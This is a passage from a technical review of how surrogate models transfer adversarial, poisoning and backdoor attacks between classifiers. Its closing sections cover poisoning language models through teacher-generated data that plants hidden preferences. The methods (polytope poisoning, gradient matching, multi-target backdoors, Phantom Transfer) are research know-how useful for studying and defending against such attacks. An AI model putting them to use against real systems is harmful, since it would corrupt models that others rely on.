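1. Split the training images between the attacker and the targets, and draw ten random samples from the attacker's share.
2. Choose a baseline network and change one setting at a time: the penalty, the depth, the width or the smoothness of the units. With five values per setting, this requires 200 training runs. Saving each network at several epochs covers training time without further runs. Katzir and Elovici trained 102 VGG-19 networks on the same dataset, so the scale is realistic.
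3. Compare surrogates whose test accuracies differ by no more than half a point, and analyse the less accurate ones separately to find where a surrogate becomes too simple.
4. Record each surrogate's loss variance, curvature and alignment with several independently trained targets. Divide the scores by their average size first, so that a penalty cannot reduce the variance merely by shrinking them.
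5. Use the same attack throughout, at a small and a large budget, and compare it with random noise of equal size.
6. Retrain some surrogates on the same sample from different starting weights, to separate the effect of the data from that of the starting point.

If transfer follows loss variance no matter which setting changes, Demontis and colleagues' explanation would extend to deep networks. If alignment and curvature predict transfer and loss variance adds nothing, the results would support Zhang and colleagues' account. If depth still matters among surrogates with equal accuracy, variance, alignment and curvature, then these measures don't capture everything that makes a good surrogate, and an attacker would have to rely on trial and error, as Mao and colleagues recommend.

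## Whether the advantage of simple surrogates depends on scarce data

Demontis and colleagues trained their surrogates on two amounts of data. Attacks from simple surrogates transferred better with both, but their lead was usually smaller when data were scarce. This contradicts the idea that simple surrogates mainly help attackers who are short of data. If they helped mainly because a complex model needs many examples before its quirks average out, their lead should have been larger with less data.

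### Why more data should favour complex surrogates

Take the earlier split of a surrogate's gradient into a useful part of length 1, a systematic error b and a sample-specific part c. In simple statistical models, c² falls in proportion to the number of examples, while b stays put. With m times as much data:

alignment with the useful direction = 1 / √(1 + b² + c²/m)

The next table applies this to the invented "simple" (b = 1, c = 0.3) and "complex" (b = 0.1, c = 1.2) surrogates from the previous section.

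| Amount of data | Simple surrogate | Complex surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Original amount | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Five times | 0.70 | 0.88 |

The complex surrogate overtakes the simple one at about 1.4 times the original amount of data. The crossing point depends on the invented values, but whatever the values, the simple surrogate's lead should be widest when data are scarcest, then shrink and reverse as data grow. The loss variance that Demontis and colleagues measure leads to the same expectation, since a model's loss should change less between large samples than between small ones.

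### The same surrogates on a fifth of the data

Demontis and colleagues trained each digit surrogate once on 5,900 images and once on 1,180, and attacked the same kinds of target both times. They did the same with the malware data. The table shows the average success over all twelve targets, with the complex surrogate first and the simple one second. Success means the targets' error at ε = 2 on digits and the evasion rate with 30 added features on malware.

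| Surrogate | Digits, one fifth | Digits, all | Malware, one fifth | Malware, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 41% → 64% | 22% → 69% | 46% → 59% | 43% → 62% |
| Logistic regression | 51% → 57% | 31% → 51% | 53% → 59% | 53% → 64% |
| Ridge classifier | 18% → 39% | 21% → 43% | 28% → 40% | 25% → 44% |
| RBF SVM | 57% → 64% | 57% → 68% | 54% → 60% | 51% → 62% |
| Neural network | 55% → 58% | 56% → 66% | 57% → 59% | 58% → 62% |

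The simple surrogate outperformed the complex one in every cell, but its lead was smaller with a fifth of the data than with all of it in all ten comparisons. For linear SVMs on digits, the lead was 23 points with a fifth of the data and 47 with all of it. For neural networks, it was 3 points with a fifth and 10 with all. Across the other budgets, the lead was clearly wider with less data only once, for ridge classifiers on digits at ε = 5 (26 points with less data, 22 with all of it).

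With less training data, most simple surrogates produced slightly weaker attacks, which caused 2 to 8 points less error. The exception was simple logistic regression on digits, whose attacks caused 6 points more. The complex surrogates lost almost nothing, and two of them improved greatly. Attacks built on the complex linear SVM raised the average error to 22% when it had trained on all the data and to 41% when it had trained on a fifth. Against the unregularised neural network, the same cut in data raised the error from 12% to 37%.

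Demontis and colleagues call it surprising that simple surrogates still work with a fifth of the data, and conclude that an attacker needs only a small sample of data similar to the target's. Their figures support that conclusion. They do not comment on the shrinking gap or report testing whether it changed with the amount of data.

One likely cause is the regularisation penalty. In the paper's formulas for logistic regression, C multiplies a sum over the training points, and SVMs usually work the same way. With a fifth of the points, that sum is about a fifth as large, so the same C gives the penalty five times as much relative weight. A linear SVM with C = 100 on 1,180 images is regularised roughly like one with C = 20 on 5,900. Cutting the data therefore also made the "complex" surrogates simpler, which should help them according to the paper. This would explain why logistic regression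 improved even at its simple setting, where the penalty was still fairly weak (C = 1). The unregularised neural network had no penalty to strengthen, and its result barely changed.

The same reasoning affects the expected crossover. If the attacker keeps the penalty fixed as the data grow, the penalty has less effect and the penalised model's systematic error shrinks. In the one-weight ridge example, the slope is S/(S + λ) of its true value, where S is the sum of the squared inputs, and this fraction approaches 1 as S increases. The error b stays constant only if the attacker increases the penalty in proportion to the data, or if the model is simple because of its form, as a linear classifier is.

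The penalty probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the complex ridge classifier should have benefited as well, but on digits it did slightly worse with less data. The images themselves may matter for the complex linear SVM. A weakly penalised SVM tries to fit nearly every training image, and a smaller sample contains fewer of the oddly shaped 8s and 9s that pull its weights away from what other models learn. Measuring gradient alignment at both data sizes would test this, but the paper gives only one set of alignments for digits.

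A training set of 1,180 images is not very small for telling two digits apart. A linear classifier for this task has 785 parameters, and Biggio and colleagues trained their PDF surrogates on only 100 files. The advantage of simple surrogates might still widen, as theory predicts, with a few dozen images.

### Data from a different source

Demontis and colleagues drew the surrogate's and the target's examples from the same collection. A real attacker may have plenty of images that are unlike the target's training data. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, after they tried to attack large companies' services and found they did not know how to train a surrogate. DUMB stands for dataset sources, model architecture and the balance of the ground truth (the share of examples in each class). The surrogate can match the target or differ from it on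 each, which gives eight cases, from the easiest, where all three match, to the hardest, where none do.

They built three two-class image tasks: bicycles and motorbikes, cats and dogs, and men and women. For each task they collected one dataset from Google's image search and another from Bing's, each with about 14,000 images. They removed duplicates, discarded unsuitable pictures by hand and kept 10,000 images, half from each class. They then trained three network architectures at four levels of class balance, from even to very uneven, and ran about 13,000 tests with seven published attacks and six simple image transformations.

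Alecci and colleagues found that a mismatch in data source, architecture or class balance noticeably reduced an attack's success. The published attacks transferred poorly between architectures. A difference in class balance could also weaken them greatly, and images from the rarer class were easier to push into the wrong class than images from the common one. Simple transformations, which need no surrogate, were effective.

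Both sides start with the same number of images, so the design tests a difference in source without a difference in quantity. A gap between sources acts like the systematic error b, because collecting more images through Bing does not make them more like Google's. The gap in this study was probably mild, since the same people checked both datasets by the same standards. It could be larger for an attacker who scrapes images for a task that a company has labelled under its own rules.

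Class balance is easy to overlook in work on scarce data. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 examples of internet traffic, of which 20 are attacks. The total may be enough for a simple classifier, but the surrogate has only 20 examples from which to learn what an attack looks like. This problem did not arise in Demontis and colleagues' digit task because its two classes were nearly equal in size.

These experiments compared architectures but did not vary the strength of regularisation, so they do not show whether strong regularisation helps when the surrogate is trained on a different dataset from the target's. It might help if the penalty keeps the surrogate from relying on patterns specific to its own training data, but it cannot make the surrogate learn features that are missing from the attacker's images.

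### Labelling data with the target's answers

An attacker who can query the target has a way out of scarcity. The method that Papernot and colleagues refined starts with a small set of inputs and grows it in rounds:

1. The attacker sends the inputs to the target and records its labels.
2. The attacker trains a surrogate on these labelled inputs.
3. For each input, the attacker uses the surrogate's gradient to make a new one, shifted in a direction in which the surrogate's output changes quickly.
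4. The attacker adds the new inputs to the set and starts again.

Each round doubles the set, so 100 inputs become 800 after three rounds. To limit the number of queries, Papernot and colleagues added reservoir sampling, which keeps a fixed-size random selection of the new inputs in later rounds. They also extended the method from deep-network surrogates to logistic regression and SVMs. The surrogates matched the labels of four kinds of target (deep networks, logistic regression, SVMs and nearest-neighbour classifiers) more than 80% of the time.

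Querying the target favours a more complex surrogate than the attacker would otherwise choose, for two reasons. First, it gives the attacker more examples, which should shrink the sample-specific part of a complex surrogate's gradient. Second, the target supplies the labels, so a surrogate that fits every example closely learns some of the target's own quirks, which the attacker wants to copy. With true labels, such a surrogate would partly fit quirks that the target does not share.

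The query budget limits this benefit. A two-class target that returns only a label reveals at most one bit per query, so 800 queries reveal at most 800 bits. A linear digit classifier has 785 parameters, so this is about one bit per parameter, roughly enough to determine the sign of each weight. A strongly regularised surrogate may be the better choice when the attacker knows so little. A service that returns confidence scores reveals more per query.

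Agreement on labels is also weak evidence that attacks will transfer. Two complex linear SVMs in the digit experiment, each with about 3% error, must have agreed on at least 94% of the images, yet their gradient alignment averaged only 0.14. A surrogate that matches 80% of the target's labels could be better or worse aligned than those two, depending on its decision boundary. The attacker in Demontis and colleagues' experiments made no queries, so the results cannot show whether querying reduces the advantage of simple surrogates.

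### A linear surrogate against language models

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) compared surrogates of very different complexity in attacks on large language models, which none of the earlier experiments targeted. These models read a written description of a network connection, based on numerical features such as the number of bytes sent, and decide whether the connection is part of an attack. The attacker could change only the features that the sender of the traffic controls, had no access to the target, and trained surrogates on public benchmark data.

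Li used three kinds of surrogate: logistic regression, a neural network and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The table gives the share of connections correctly classified before the attack that the language model misclassified after it, averaged over three budgets.

| Dataset | Target | XGBoost | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | LLaMA3-8B | 35.4% | 31.2% | 33.4% |
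| NSL-KDD | Qwen3-14B | 30.3% | 25.7% | 42.2% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Mistral-7B | 71.7% | 72.9% | 70.6% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Qwen3-14B | 76.8% | 77.4% | 82.1% |
| RT-IoT2022 | Gemma2-9B | 50.6% | 52.0% | 44.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | Qwen3-8B | 59.4% | 49.9% | 40.4% |
| HIKARI-2021 | LLaMA3-8B | 47.9% | 47.8% | 56.6% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Qwen3-8B | 28.7% | 39.6% | 34.3% |
| Mean | | 50.1% | 49.6% | 50.5% |

The means are almost identical, but the results in individual rows differ widely. Logistic regression beat XGBoost in four of the eight rows, by up to 12 points, and lost in the other four, by up to 19 points. It was the best of the three surrogates in three rows and the worst in three. An attacker who picked it without knowing the target would do about as well on average as with XGBoost, but could do much worse in a particular case.

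The targets may also react to almost any change in their text, so that the choice of surrogate hardly matters. In a separate check on RT-IoT2022 with LLaMA3-8B as the target, random changes to the same features succeeded 45% of the time, and changes guided by XGBoost succeeded 61% of the time. When Li presented the connections in a different text format, the random changes did slightly better than the guided ones. Raising the budget from 1% to 50% of each feature's range increased the language models' average error by no more than 12 points on any of the five datasets.

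Li did not vary the amount of training data, so the result does not show that logistic regression would hold up better than XGBoost when data are scarce. The study compares algorithms, which Demontis and colleagues would not rank by complexity. Li also warns against concluding that any simple surrogate is always enough.

### More data for the target

The size of the target's training set is a separate matter from the size of the attacker's. In *Adversarial EXEmples*, Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020) attacked neural networks that detect Windows malware from a program's raw bytes. They changed parts of the file that do not affect what the program does, and altering about 2% of the input bytes was enough against most detectors. One network design had two versions, one trained on the public EMBER dataset and the other on a private dataset with more than ten times as many samples.

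The bigger training set did not make the detector noticeably more robust, and the network's design mattered more. Every attack worked well against a detector that mostly ignores where in the file a feature occurs, but only attacks that shift the file's content worked well against one that keeps track of position. The private collection differs from EMBER in more than size, so comparing them doesn't fully isolate the effect of having more data.

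Demetrio and colleagues' finding is a warning to defenders who hope more data will protect them, but it is not evidence about how much data an attacker needs to train a surrogate.

### Data size and complexity together

None of these studies widely varied the amount of surrogate data while also varying complexity on modern networks. Demontis and colleagues used two data sizes and small networks, with about 42,000 weights for digits and about a million for malware. Mao and colleagues trained much larger surrogates, but always on about 500 images per class, so their finding that depth made no difference on objects covers only that amount of data.

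The CIFAR-10 experiment in the previous section could also test whether the advantage depends on scarce data. Repeating its 200 training runs with 1%, 5% and 20% of the attacker's images would add about a quarter to the training time, if the time for a run is proportional to the number of images. The experiment should use both a fixed penalty for the attacker and one rescaled to keep the same weight relative to the data. If the advantage of simple surrogates grows with less data only when the penalty is rescaled, the fixed settings on digits and malware hid the effect that theory predicts.

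The sweep should also include surrogates that start from published weights. An attacker with 250 photographs would rarely train a large network from scratch, and a pretrained network has already learned from a much larger collection. The surrogate's complexity then has little to do with how much data the attacker has, so a rule derived from surrogates trained from scratch may not apply.

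## Whether the poisoning result holds for deep networks

Demontis and colleagues found their matching rule with linear classifiers and RBF SVMs, and used neural networks only as targets. Poisoned digits built on a complex linear SVM harmed the networks more than those built on simple logistic regression. The matching rule might explain this, but a linear surrogate is a poor match for a neural network at any setting.

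Cinà and colleagues observe that most poisoning attacks on models the attacker cannot see rely on surrogates. For deep networks, how closely the surrogate must resemble the target depends largely on the kind of poisoning.

### Availability poisoning

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, gave the attacker the target's training data, architecture and training procedure, so the surrogate matched the target as closely as possible. Their results show roughly how much damage poisoning can do with such a surrogate.

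Their attack, TGDA, follows the same poisoning gradient as Demontis and colleagues' attack but avoids computing the inverse Hessian. The gradient requires only the product of that inverse and one vector, which the iterative conjugate gradient method can approximate in time proportional to the number of weights. A second network, the generator, turns clean images into poisoned ones without changing their labels, so the attacker adjusts one set of weights instead of thousands of images. The attack alternates one update of the generator with 20 updates of the model under attack. At the end, the target trains from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together.

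The next table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when the attacker added 3% poisoned images. The label-flipping attack only assigns wrong labels. The best earlier attack varies by row.

| Data and target | Accuracy without poison | Label flipping | Best earlier attack | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
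| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 1.13 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 2.05 | 5.54 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that neural networks are generally more robust than logistic regression to this kind of poisoning, and that convolutional networks are more robust still. But this ranking depends on the measure. On MNIST, TGDA increased error by a factor of about 1.4 for logistic regression and about 2.3 for the convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's error doubled, and it lost more accuracy than the small convolutional network.

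Earlier attacks on neural networks had even less effect. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) reports that Muñoz-González and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy by less than 1%. That attack, which runs the learner's training steps backwards, had looked effective on 1,000 MNIST images. On the full dataset, it took 2,153 hours to run against the convolutional network and lowered its accuracy by 0.09 points.

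Part of the difference comes from the amount of clean data. Lu and colleagues ran this attack and the original SVM attack on two digits with the poison fixed at 3%, and both became less effective as the training set grew. The matching rule therefore comes from conditions that favour the attacker, since those experiments used at most 500 training images and a mismatched surrogate could weaken the attack considerably. Against a network trained on 42,000 digits, even an attacker who knew the architecture gained only one or two points.

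A surrogate of the wrong architecture would probably do worse than this, but surrogates sometimes beat the white-box attack in Demontis and colleagues' experiments. Averaging over many surrogates did not help here. MetaPoison, an attack designed for targeted poisoning, optimises its images against 24 models at once. It was the best earlier attack on CIFAR-10, but TGDA did more than twice as much damage.

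### A limit that no surrogate removes

Too little poisoned data can make an attack impossible, however good the surrogate is. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, show that an attacker cannot make training end at certain target weights unless the ratio of poisoned to clean data exceeds a threshold.

Logistic regression with two classes shows why. Training can only settle at w_p if the gradients of the clean and poisoned data cancel there:

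g_clean + ε · g_poison = 0

Here ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones, and each g is an average gradient with respect to the weights. Taking the dot product of both sides with w_p turns this into an equation between single numbers. A point that w_p classifies with margin z contributes −z/(1 + eᶻ) to the poison's side. However the attacker chooses the point, z/(1 + eᶻ) is never larger than about 0.278. So the poison can cancel the clean data only if:

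ε ≥ (w_p · g_clean) / 0.278

If w_p · g_clean is 0.02, the attacker needs at least 7.2% as many poisoned points as clean ones. If the attacker can add only 3%, no set of poisoned points is enough.

With c classes, the constant becomes W((c − 1)/e), where W is Lambert's function, the inverse of x·eˣ. For ten classes it is about 1.1. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for the attack to succeed. It depends only on the target's weights and clean data, so a surrogate that matches the target perfectly faces the same threshold as any other. When poison fails to transfer at a low ratio, the ratio may be the cause, not the surrogate.

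### Data that networks cannot learn from

Another kind of availability poisoning perturbs the existing training images, often all of them, to produce what are called unlearnable examples. People who publish their photographs could use this method to stop others from training on them. In Lu and colleagues' 2022 formulation, each image x_i becomes x_i + σ_i and keeps its correct label, and the size of σ_i is capped. The aim is for a model trained only on these images to do badly on clean ones.

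Three per cent of poisoned points must outweigh the clean data, which pull the model towards the right answer, but when every image is perturbed there may be no clean data to counteract the poison. If the perturbation predicts the label well, a network can rely on it and neglect the content of the picture. Many architectures could learn such a shortcut, so this kind of poison should depend less on the surrogate's architecture than TGDA's does. Critics still doubt that it protects anyone reliably, since the publisher cannot know how someone will later train on the images.

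Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) give some support to the idea that a generic surrogate can be enough for a poisoning attack. In *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers*, they attacked neural networks that decode wireless signals. These receivers keep retraining on pilots, which are known symbols sent so that the receiver can adjust to the channel. The attacker collects pilots, trains an ordinary feedforward network on them, and uses it to compute interference that corrupts later pilots.

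The targets included a receiver modeled on a classical interference-cancelling algorithm, a ResNet-based receiver and a plain neural network. Wu, Jiang and colleagues report that the attack transferred to these types in simulations, and did more damage to receivers trained to adapt quickly. But the receivers learn from only a few pilots at a time, which makes them easier to poison than a classifier trained once on thousands of images.

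### Four ways a surrogate can differ from its target

For targeted poisoning, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe an attacker's position along four dimensions, whose initials make up the name of their model:

- Features: which of the target's input features the attacker knows.
- Algorithms: how much the attacker knows about the learning algorithm and its parameters.
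- Instances: which training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

The first three dimensions determine how the surrogate differs from the target. Complexity is only part of the algorithm dimension, which is often the only one that transfer experiments vary. Suciu and colleagues point out that security companies are more likely to keep their features secret than their algorithms. A malware detector might combine a program's visible behaviour with a private reputation score, and a surrogate that matched the detector's complexity would still lack the score.

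Their attack, StingRay, tries to make a classifier mislabel one chosen input while leaving its overall accuracy intact. The attacker starts with training examples that resemble the chosen input and already have the label the attacker wants, then alters some of their features to make them more similar to it. The attacker retrains the surrogate with the altered examples included, and continues until the surrogate mislabels the chosen input or the budget runs out. The attacker also uses the surrogate to estimate how much the attack will lower the target classifier's accuracy.

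A poor surrogate is therefore an unreliable test of whether the attack has worked. If the attacker has only some of the training examples, the poison may exploit gaps in that sample that the target's training data fill. The poison then changes the surrogate's prediction but not the target's.

For image classifiers, the attacker makes the poisoned images resemble the chosen image in the features of one of the network's internal layers. Suciu and colleagues chose the third hidden layer. Earlier research had found that features in lower layers transfer better between networks, so matching a lower layer makes the surrogate's architecture matter less. However, it also requires larger changes to the images, which make the poison more visible.

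Suciu and colleagues report that their poisoning attack, StingRay, worked on four applications, which used a convolutional network, a linear SVM and random forests, and that it remained effective for a range of attackers with partial knowledge. An existing evasion attack did worse than expected under the same limits. This is some evidence that poisoning need not depend more than evasion does on how closely the surrogate matches the target. But the two attacks had different goals, and StingRay tests its poison by retraining, which the evasion attack cannot do.

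### Building poison on several networks

In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) assumed that the attacker could not query the target and did not know its architecture. Their attacker collects similar data, trains several networks on it and makes poison that works on all of them.

Feature collision, the older method in the comparison, perturbs an image of, say, a ship until a network's internal features for it nearly match those for a particular image of a frog. A classifier trained to label the perturbed image a ship will probably label the frog a ship too. But two networks represent images differently, so a collision in the surrogate may not occur in the target.

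Zhu and colleagues replace the collision with a weaker condition. If φ(x) is the feature vector of image x, the frog's features only have to be a weighted average of those of the k poisoned images:

φ(frog) = c₁φ(p₁) + … + c_kφ(p_k)

The weights cⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1, so the frog lies inside the polytope whose corners are the poisoned images. Any linear classifier that labels every corner "ship" must also label the frog "ship", because the region a linear classifier assigns to one label is convex.

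For example, suppose a network with two features maps two poisoned images to (0, 2) and (4, 0) and the frog to (2, 1). The frog is halfway between them, so a linear classifier's score for it is the average of their scores. If both scores are positive, the frog's is too, even though the frog is more than two units away from either image.

This leaves more room for differences between networks, because the weights can vary from one surrogate to the next and the frog may lie near different corners in different networks. To get further variety without training more networks, Zhu and colleagues also use dropout, which switches off random units in each surrogate while they compute the poison.

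#### When the target retrains only its last layer

In Zhu and colleagues' first experiments, the target's owner took a network already trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained a new final layer on 500 more, five of them poisoned. The attacker wanted one particular frog image classified as a ship, and the researchers repeated the attack for 50 frog images. They used 18 surrogates, three from each of six architectures. The targets used the same six architectures, with different random starting weights, and two that no surrogate used, ResNet18 and DenseNet121.

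Feature collision succeeded no more than half the time against any target, while the polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more against most of them. With 50 frogs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so small differences between targets mean little.

The attack also transferred when the surrogates and the target had no training images in common. In that setting, it worked better on high-capacity networks such as DPN92 and DenseNet121 than on smaller ones such as SENet18 and MobileNetV2. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because larger networks overfit more to their training data. The result agrees with Demontis and colleagues' finding that complex targets are easier to poison.

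This setting is close to the one the matching rule comes from, because the only part of the target trained on the poison is a linear classifier. The attacker does not need to guess the classifier's complexity but is uncertain about the frozen network underneath. Using several surrogates reduces that uncertainty.

#### When the whole network retrains

The attack became much harder when the target's owner retrained every layer. Poison built on the last layer's features, this time with 12 surrogates from four architectures, almost never worked. It failed every time against ResNet50, although the surrogates included that architecture, and succeeded most often against ResNet18, which they did not include.

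In this experiment, low-capacity targets were easier to poison, the reverse of the result for a retrained last layer. Zhu and colleagues explain this by the target's ability to generalise. A larger network that learns from the poisoned images may still tell them apart from the frog.

The attack improved greatly when Zhu and colleagues applied the polytope condition at several depths of each surrogate, succeeding more than 60% of the time against every architecture among the surrogates. They note that cutting a network at several depths amounts to attacking a set of shallower, lower-capacity networks. The gain might therefore come from the simpler surrogates, but the attack still used the full-depth networks too, and the set of surrogates also became more varied.

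GoogLeNet, which was not among these surrogates and differs most from them in design, remained very hard to attack. This is the study's clearest sign that architecture matters when the whole target network is retrained.

### Gradient matching and the benchmark

Zhu and colleagues built their poison using the features of fixed networks. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping et al., 2021) introduced gradient matching, which instead uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The attacker finds the weight change that would make a trained model mislabel the chosen image, then perturbs a few training images so that learning from them, with their correct labels, pushes the weights in the same direction.

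The method takes less computation than tracing the effects of each perturbation through retraining, and it works on networks trained from scratch. But it depends on a kind of gradient alignment. The attack transfers only if the perturbed images also push the target network's weights in a harmful direction, and those weights differ from the surrogate's.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tested gradient matching when the attacker knows the target's architecture and training procedure. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes and tried to get each one classified as each of the other nine classes, with 1% of the training data poisoned and eight training runs per attack. The average success rate was 78.94%, but success varied widely between attacks. Of the 900 attacks, 58.67% succeeded in every run and 17.44% succeeded in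 fewer than 40% of runs.

Much of this difference was predictable from clean models. Xu and colleagues trained 100 such models and recorded how often they classified each image correctly during training. For some choices of wrong class, attacks succeeded on average 47.28% of the time on the images classified most reliably and 93.83% of the time on those classified least reliably. An image that clean models often get wrong probably lies near a decision boundary, so a small change in the weights is enough for the attack to succeed.

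These figures are from white-box attacks. Xu and colleagues add that attacks using surrogates "suffer a severe performance drop", and cite *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020). Schwarzschild and colleagues built a common benchmark for poisoning and backdoor attacks, and found that success depends heavily on the test set-up and that existing attacks may not carry over to realistic conditions.

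Images also vary in how easy they are to attack, so two surrogates tested on different sets of images could differ by many points just because one set was easier. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by attacking the same 50 frog images throughout, but they tried only one pair of classes, and Xu and colleagues found that the choice of class can change success rates considerably.

### Backdoors

A simple backdoor, such as a white square paired with a wrong label, needs no surrogate. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, found that this backdoor worked against a ResNet-18 on 87.8% of images with the square when 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training images had it.

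Surrogates become useful when the backdoor has several target classes. The same square might then make the network classify cats and dogs as trucks, and ships as birds. This is harder to learn because the network has to recognise the original class as well as the square. With five target classes assigned at random, the attack's success rate fell to 50.7% at the same poisoning rate.

Wang, Tian and colleagues used a surrogate to choose a better assignment. They averaged its internal features for each class, grouped classes with similar averages, and gave each group the target classes that were furthest away overall. They then tested whether the surrogate had to match the target model. The next table gives the success rates for five target classes on CIFAR-10. The target model was always a ResNet-18, trained in the same way as the surrogate in the first column of results.

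| Share of data poisoned | ResNet-18, SGD | VGG16, SGD | MobileNetV2, SGD | ResNet-18, Adam | VGG16, Adam | MobileNetV2, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 73.0% | 72.9% | 71.6% | 72.3% | 69.7% | 74.5% |
| 0.4% | 83.1% | 82.6% | 82.7% | 82.2% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| 1% | 87.7% | 86.8% | 86.9% | 87.2% | 86.6% | 86.2% |

Across all the poisoning rates tested, changing the surrogate's architecture or optimiser (SGD or Adam, two methods of updating the weights) altered the result by at most 3.28 points, and by less than one point in 18 of 25 cases. At the lowest rate, where the gaps were widest, the standard deviation over five runs was between one and 4.5 points, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

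This experiment does show that a mismatch did little harm on the task the surrogate performed. At 0.2% poison, choosing the assignment with a surrogate gained about 22 points over the random assignment, and the worst mismatch lost only about three of those points. But the surrogate only chose which class should turn into which, and had no part in designing the square. That choice is easy to transfer because any competent network will place cats closer to dogs than to trucks.

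The result therefore says little about backdoors whose triggers the attacker optimises on a surrogate. It also covers only one target architecture.

### Language models

In poisoning attacks on language models, the attacker usually uses a model to generate the training data. This model serves as the surrogate, although nobody computes a gradient through the target's training. Researchers call the attacker's model the teacher and the target the student.

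In subliminal learning (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a student model picks up a teacher model's preference from outputs that seem unrelated to it. For example, a student trained on random number strings from a teacher that has a preference for owls may develop the same preference. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect as failing when the teacher and student are different models. When Qwen models were trained on data from GPT-4o, the measured effect fell almost to zero. This fits the explanation that the hidden signal depends on both models having started from the same weights.

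Draganov and colleagues found a related effect that does transfer between different models. They trained student models on ordinary questions and short answers written by a teacher model with a hidden preference for a person, religion or country. The teachers were Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1, and the students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. The students picked up the preference in nearly all combinations.

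The main exception came from the data rather than from a mismatch between the models. GPT-4.1 failed to produce effective pro-Stalin data, and Draganov and colleagues suggest that it may have refused to adopt the attitude. GPT-4.1 did become pro-Stalin when trained on data from Gemma-3.

The next table shows how often the attack succeeded on student models from other model families when Gemma-3 generated the data. The results for the two GPT models come from the main dataset, with a random tenth removed as a control. The other three students trained on 20,000 examples.

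| Student | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 66% | 78% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 38% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 74% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12% | 96% |

The last three students never named the target after training on equivalent clean data. How closely a student is related to the teacher does not explain the differences. Gemma-4 comes from the same developer as the teacher, yet it was the least affected of the five for Reagan and the fourth most affected for Catholicism. The attacker's choice of target mattered at least as much, and Llama and Qwen swapped places in the ranking between the two targets.

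For each of 30 public figures, Draganov and colleagues trained Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on identical data from GPT-4.1 Mini. In larger students, the attack raised preference for more of these figures. This is further evidence that higher capacity can make a target easier to poison, but because the teacher was always the same, it does not show which teacher works best.

Draganov and colleagues propose that models learn common associations in pretraining between subtle patterns of wording and particular people and places. A teacher's text could then carry a signal that any student with those associations can pick up. Consistent with this idea, the effect survived when another model paraphrased the answers, and it was stronger when the questions were open-ended, which left the teacher more freedom in its wording. Draganov and colleagues have not identified the patterns.

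### Why some poison needs a matching surrogate

These results suggest that poison transfers best between similar models when the attacker has tuned it to a particular model's training. The similarity matters less when the poison plants a feature that most models learn easily. Tuned poison relies on a gradient that depends on the surrogate's weights, so the gradient is different for another model. A planted white square requires no gradient, because it predicts its label perfectly and almost any network will learn it.

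The cases fit this explanation to different degrees:

| Poison | Tuned to particular models? | Effect of a mismatch | Fits the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability, SVMs (Demontis and colleagues) | Yes | Often a large loss | Yes |
| Availability, linear targets at 20% poison (Demontis and colleagues) | Yes | Simple logistic and ridge surrogates beat the match | No |
| Gradient matching (Xu and colleagues) | Yes | Severe drop with surrogates | Yes |
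| Polytope at several depths (Zhu and colleagues) | Yes, to 12 networks | GoogLeNet hard to reach | Yes |
| Polytope on the last layer, whole network retrained (Zhu and colleagues) | Yes, to 12 networks | ResNet50 included but never fooled, ResNet18 left out but fooled most | No |
| Backdoor with several target classes (Wang, Tian and colleagues) | Only the choice of classes | At most 3.28 points | Yes, but a weak test |
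| Subliminal learning (Cloud and colleagues) | No | Effect almost disappears | No |
| Phantom Transfer (Draganov and colleagues) | No | Still works across families | Yes |

In subliminal learning, nobody optimised the number strings against the student, yet the effect needed a shared starting point, so poison can be specific to a model without being tuned. Transfer may depend instead on whether the poison carries the same information for both models. Strings of numbers may carry information only for a model with nearly the same weights as the teacher, while wording that suggests a country or a religion carries it for any model trained on enough text. Tuned poison is often specific because optimisation exploits whatever works on the surrogate, including its quirks. Optimising over several networks removes some of those quirks, which is why Zhu and colleagues' attack could reach architectures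 that it had not used.

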